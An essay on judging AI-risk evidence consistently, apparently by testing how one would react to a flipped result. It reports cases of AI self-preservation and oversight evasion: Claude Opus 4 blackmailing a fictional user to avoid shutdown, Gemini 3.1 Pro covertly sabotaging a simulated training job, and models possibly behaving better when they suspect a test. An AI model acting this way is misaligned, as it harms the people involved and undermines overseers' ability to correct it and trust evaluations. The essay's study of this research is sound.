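People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. This bias blind spot is a reason to doubt their predictions of how they would have reacted to a flipped result. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, attribute it partly to people's faith in their own introspection. Someone who looks inward for bias and finds none will tend to take that as proof that they are unbiased.

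Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, asked 1,014 people to predict reactions to 16 everyday situations. In one, a professor evaluates a job candidate she knows and likes, whose publication record is average. Some participants predicted what they would think in her place, and others predicted what a professor called Nancy would think. On a scale from −4 to 4, where a higher score meant more influence from existing attitudes, predictions averaged 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for the participants themselves. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the two averages would have been equal if both sets of predictions were accurate. The gap was wider among those who believed most strongly that bias is common.

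In a later experiment with 1,009 people, Wang and Jeon had some participants predict their own reaction and another person's side by side. The gap disappeared, with scores of 1.11 for themselves and 1.14 for the other person. This happened because participants became more charitable to the other person, not because they saw more bias in themselves. Comparing yourself with an opponent may make you fairer to the opponent without helping you notice your own double standard.

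Someone who admits they would have rated the flipped study differently deserves more trust than someone who denies it, because the blind spot makes denial more likely.

The participants in 1984 presumably had the same blind spot, yet the instruction still helped them. They may have predicted their reactions better than Wang and Jeon's results suggest. Or they may have predicted poorly, and the question helped because it made them look at the methods again. If the second explanation is right, a person who answers "just as credible" without rereading the study will get little from the test.

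## Using the test on evidence about AI risk

People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe accuse each other of judging evidence by the conclusion it supports. The three examples below show how to check for this by imagining that a result had come out the other way. Only the use of the conformity test on AI, near the end, comes from a published source.

### Demonstration studies

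A demonstration study is an AI safety experiment that shows a bad behaviour can occur in some setting. It does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in use. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, in a response quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

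People who already think an AI catastrophe is likely tend to see such a study as concrete evidence of something they could previously argue for only in theory, while those who think it unlikely tend to find the set-up too artificial to matter. This pattern looks a lot like biased assimilation, though it is an informal observation and not a survey finding.

The critics do have some evidence. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the purpose was to create a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". If a model decided to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane, and they kept removing options until the harmful one was the best left. Lynch also said that the model could always have accepted being replaced. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, called the method behind such tests flawed and "effectively designed to grab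 headlines".

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make a more careful case in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, went through the recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

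Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in much of the research on AI scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. They also suspect motivated reasoning, because most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon. Members of that group may want to have been right that AI is dangerous, even though they presumably don't want it to be.

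One of the paper's suggestions is close to Galef's test. In some studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the task. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that wavers between two desserts because it has been told to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better. The conflict has the same form, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. Unlike Galef's test, which changes the result, this comparison changes the cover story.

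Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine how researchers measure emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A low rate in another study might therefore have little to do with the bad examples. Anyone who uses these findings to dismiss a study reporting 12.9 percent should be equally skeptical of one reporting 3.7 percent.

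Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, replied to critics that the team had clearly described it as stress-testing, not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research felt that the critics were grouping his work with weaker studies, and Summerfield and colleagues do credit his 2024 paper with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who worked on the blackmail study too, agrees that the field needs better experimental design but thinks it will also keep needing faster, less rigorous exploration. That seems reasonable, because researchers need a finely calibrated judge to show that a treatment reduces a behavior by a tenth, but not to show for the first time that the behavior can happen.

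### Flipping the blackmail result

The opposite result, in which models take the same test and don't blackmail anyone, has since happened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score.

If you dismissed the 96 percent because the scenario was unlike real use, you can't take the clean score as reassurance, because the scenario is no more realistic now. Consistency also requires giving the clean score some weight if you took the 96 percent as a serious warning. To treat the two results differently, you need an objection that applies to only one of them.

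| Objection | Does it weaken the blackmail result? | Does it weaken the clean result? |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is unlike real use | Yes | Yes |
| The researchers closed off harmless options | Yes | No, it makes refusing more impressive |
| The developer trained the model on similar scenarios | No | Yes |
| The model may not take the scenario as real | Yes, it may be acting out a story | Yes, it may behave better when it suspects a test |

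Someone who says "contrived" and means that the scenario is unrealistic has to discount both the blackmail and the clean score. If they mean that the researchers pushed the model too hard, they can discount the blackmail and still find the clean score reassuring, but they should say that this is their objection.

The worried side has a good objection to some of the clean scores. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Anthropic's work, reports that the company trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail afterwards, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The researchers warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

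They had more success with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these conversations produced as good a result on the test with a 28th of the text. The conversations also look much less like the test, so it is harder to dismiss the improvement as the result of practising for it. Anthropic still admits that its auditing can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action.

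Kutasov and colleagues think that in the original blackmail, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their explanation gives the unworried side some support because it makes the result weaker evidence of a settled goal, although a model that acts out a story with access to somebody's real email could still do harm.

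*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports both alarming and reassuring results from a single scenario. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a simulated AI training job in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in a total of 200 runs. Readers could quote either the 11 runs or the 200, depending on whether they are worried about AI risk.

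They should both consider the researchers' warning that they were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If another model showed no failures, the researchers may only have missed the version of the scenario in which it would fail. Twenty runs per model is also a small sample. A model that sabotages one run in ten would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12 percent of the time.

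### When the two results differ in force

A person can take an alarming result more seriously than a clean one without applying a double standard. Suppose a safety test flags 40 percent of the models that would misbehave in use and 5 percent of the rest. A model that would misbehave is eight times as likely to be flagged as one that wouldn't, so a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 8. The test gives a clean result to 60 percent of the models that would misbehave and 95 percent of the rest, so a clean result only multiplies those odds by about 0.63.

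If 100 out of 1,000 models would misbehave, and the test flags 40 of those and 45 of the other 900, then a flagged model has a 47 percent chance of being one that would misbehave, up from 10 percent. Of the 915 models that pass, 60 would misbehave, so a pass only lowers the chance from 10 to 6.6 percent.

These rates are invented, and much of the argument about contrived tests is about the true rates. If the test flagged 40 percent of good and bad models alike, you would learn nothing from either result. If it flagged 95 percent of bad models and 40 percent of good ones, a positive would multiply the odds that a model is bad by only 2.4, while a pass would cut those odds to a twelfth. So someone who thinks researchers can push almost any model into misbehaving should treat a pass as strong evidence that a model is good.

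Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but only if the tests miss different things. With the original rates, five independent passes would cut the odds of misbehaviour to a tenth. If a model can recognise all five as tests, the five passes may provide little more evidence than one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on tests that found no problems. It claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

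METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic had shown them to be well aligned. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is a sensible way to treat clean results from tests that may miss a lot.

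Either side could quote only the part of the review it likes. To test someone who cites METR's agreement, we can imagine that the same reviewers had concluded that the risk was high, and ask whether that person would have objected that the review was relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. The reviewers acknowledge both limitations, which apply whatever the conclusion. A worried person who quotes only the criticism should imagine the reviewers praising Anthropic's evidence on the same basis.

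Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, and a company has more reason to block a damaging review than a friendly one. The veto is therefore a reason to discount METR's agreement, but not its criticism. The discount should be modest, because Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

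Some forecasts of dangerous AI depend on AI speeding up the programming that goes into AI research, so people on both sides of the debate took an interest when METR tested AI's effect on programming speed in 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers were 19 percent slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

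If the same 16 people had been 19 percent faster, many who quoted the slowdown as evidence against AI hype would probably have said that 16 people prove nothing. Many enthusiasts who dismissed the slowdown for that reason would probably have shared the speed-up.

The small number of developers counts equally against both versions, and it is less damaging than it sounds because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. Inexperience with Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, is an objection only to the slowdown, since it could help explain that result but would have made a speed-up more impressive. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 56 percent of the participants had never used Cursor, and he suspects that such tools take longer to learn than people expect. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience got faster. Enthusiasts can fairly use this objection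 to question whether practised users would be slower, but not to deny that these developers were slower.

In August 2025 METR began another experiment, with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the experiment's data as "an unreliable signal". It estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18 percent among developers returning from the original trial, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

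Bowley found posts presenting this as new research showing an 18 percent productivity boost. That is close to a real case of the flipped result, and some people accepted it despite METR's warnings. We don't know whether the same people had complained about the size of the first trial, so we can't say that any of them applied a double standard.

The experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their normal work without AI, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a writer concerned about AI risk whose colleagues ran the experiment. The developers' choices probably removed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks. The dropouts therefore don't support skeptics who say the speed-up was exaggerated, but they do make 18 percent an unreliable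 measurement for enthusiasts to cite.

Another problem, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

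### How much evidence to demand

Some skeptics complain more broadly that the case for AI risk hardly rests on evidence at all. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that predictions of human-level AI within a few years depend on stories, improvised models and evidence about something else, such as programming benchmarks used to forecast progress in every field. Its main target is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with forecasting models attached. The post calls existential risk from AI "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

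That phrase expresses a low prior, which is a fair reason to remain unconvinced by weak evidence, as long as the skeptic can explain why the prior should be low and doesn't count it twice.

One commenter held the post to its own standard. The author tells lay readers to be very skeptical of predictive models without academic consensus behind them, but supports the criticism of *AI 2027* with two blog posts. The author agreed that these weren't a consensus either, and explained that academics had barely discussed the scenario. Another commenter pointed out that keeping current policy is also a decision and may have no better scientific support. The author answered that money could go to causes with stronger evidence.

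The commenters are right that a skeptic's confidence needs support too. Neither the prediction that advanced AI will stay under control nor the prediction that it won't can be based on replicated studies of advanced AI. But showing that the other side fails a standard doesn't help your own side meet it, and if both sides fail, both should be less confident.

When evidence is this hard to assess, people often borrow their opinions from someone they trust. In *Useful thought experiments*, Dahlgren suggests applying the conformity test by imagining that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, said AI wasn't such a big threat after all. Would you keep your view? Someone who isn't worried can imagine their favourite skeptic becoming worried. It can be reasonable to follow an expert who changes their mind, but if you would, your belief rests largely on their judgement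 and adds little independent support to theirs.

People can also demand evidence to put off a decision. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". She proposes rules that would produce better evidence, such as requiring developers to register models and document risky behaviour.

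The tobacco history is a reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for more proof, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is already good enough. Both sides can use Galef's question. People who want proof of harm before regulating AI can ask whether they also want proof before believing that regulation will stifle innovation. If they instead find the present evidence of danger sufficient, they can ask whether they would accept equally thin evidence from a company that its model is safe.

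Planned Obsolescence says science's strict standards could prove deadly in the case of AI, because the technology is moving faster than researchers can study it. But it also predicts, awkwardly for its own side, that relaxing those standards in policymaking would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI laws.

Gupta and colleagues offer a way to be cautious without lowering the standard of evidence. They accept that people may have to act on weak evidence when waiting could be disastrous, but object to calling that evidence settled. In their view, showing that a model can misbehave is enough to justify monitoring it and investigating further. The case for restricting its release is stronger if researchers also show that the misbehaviour causes harm under realistic conditions.
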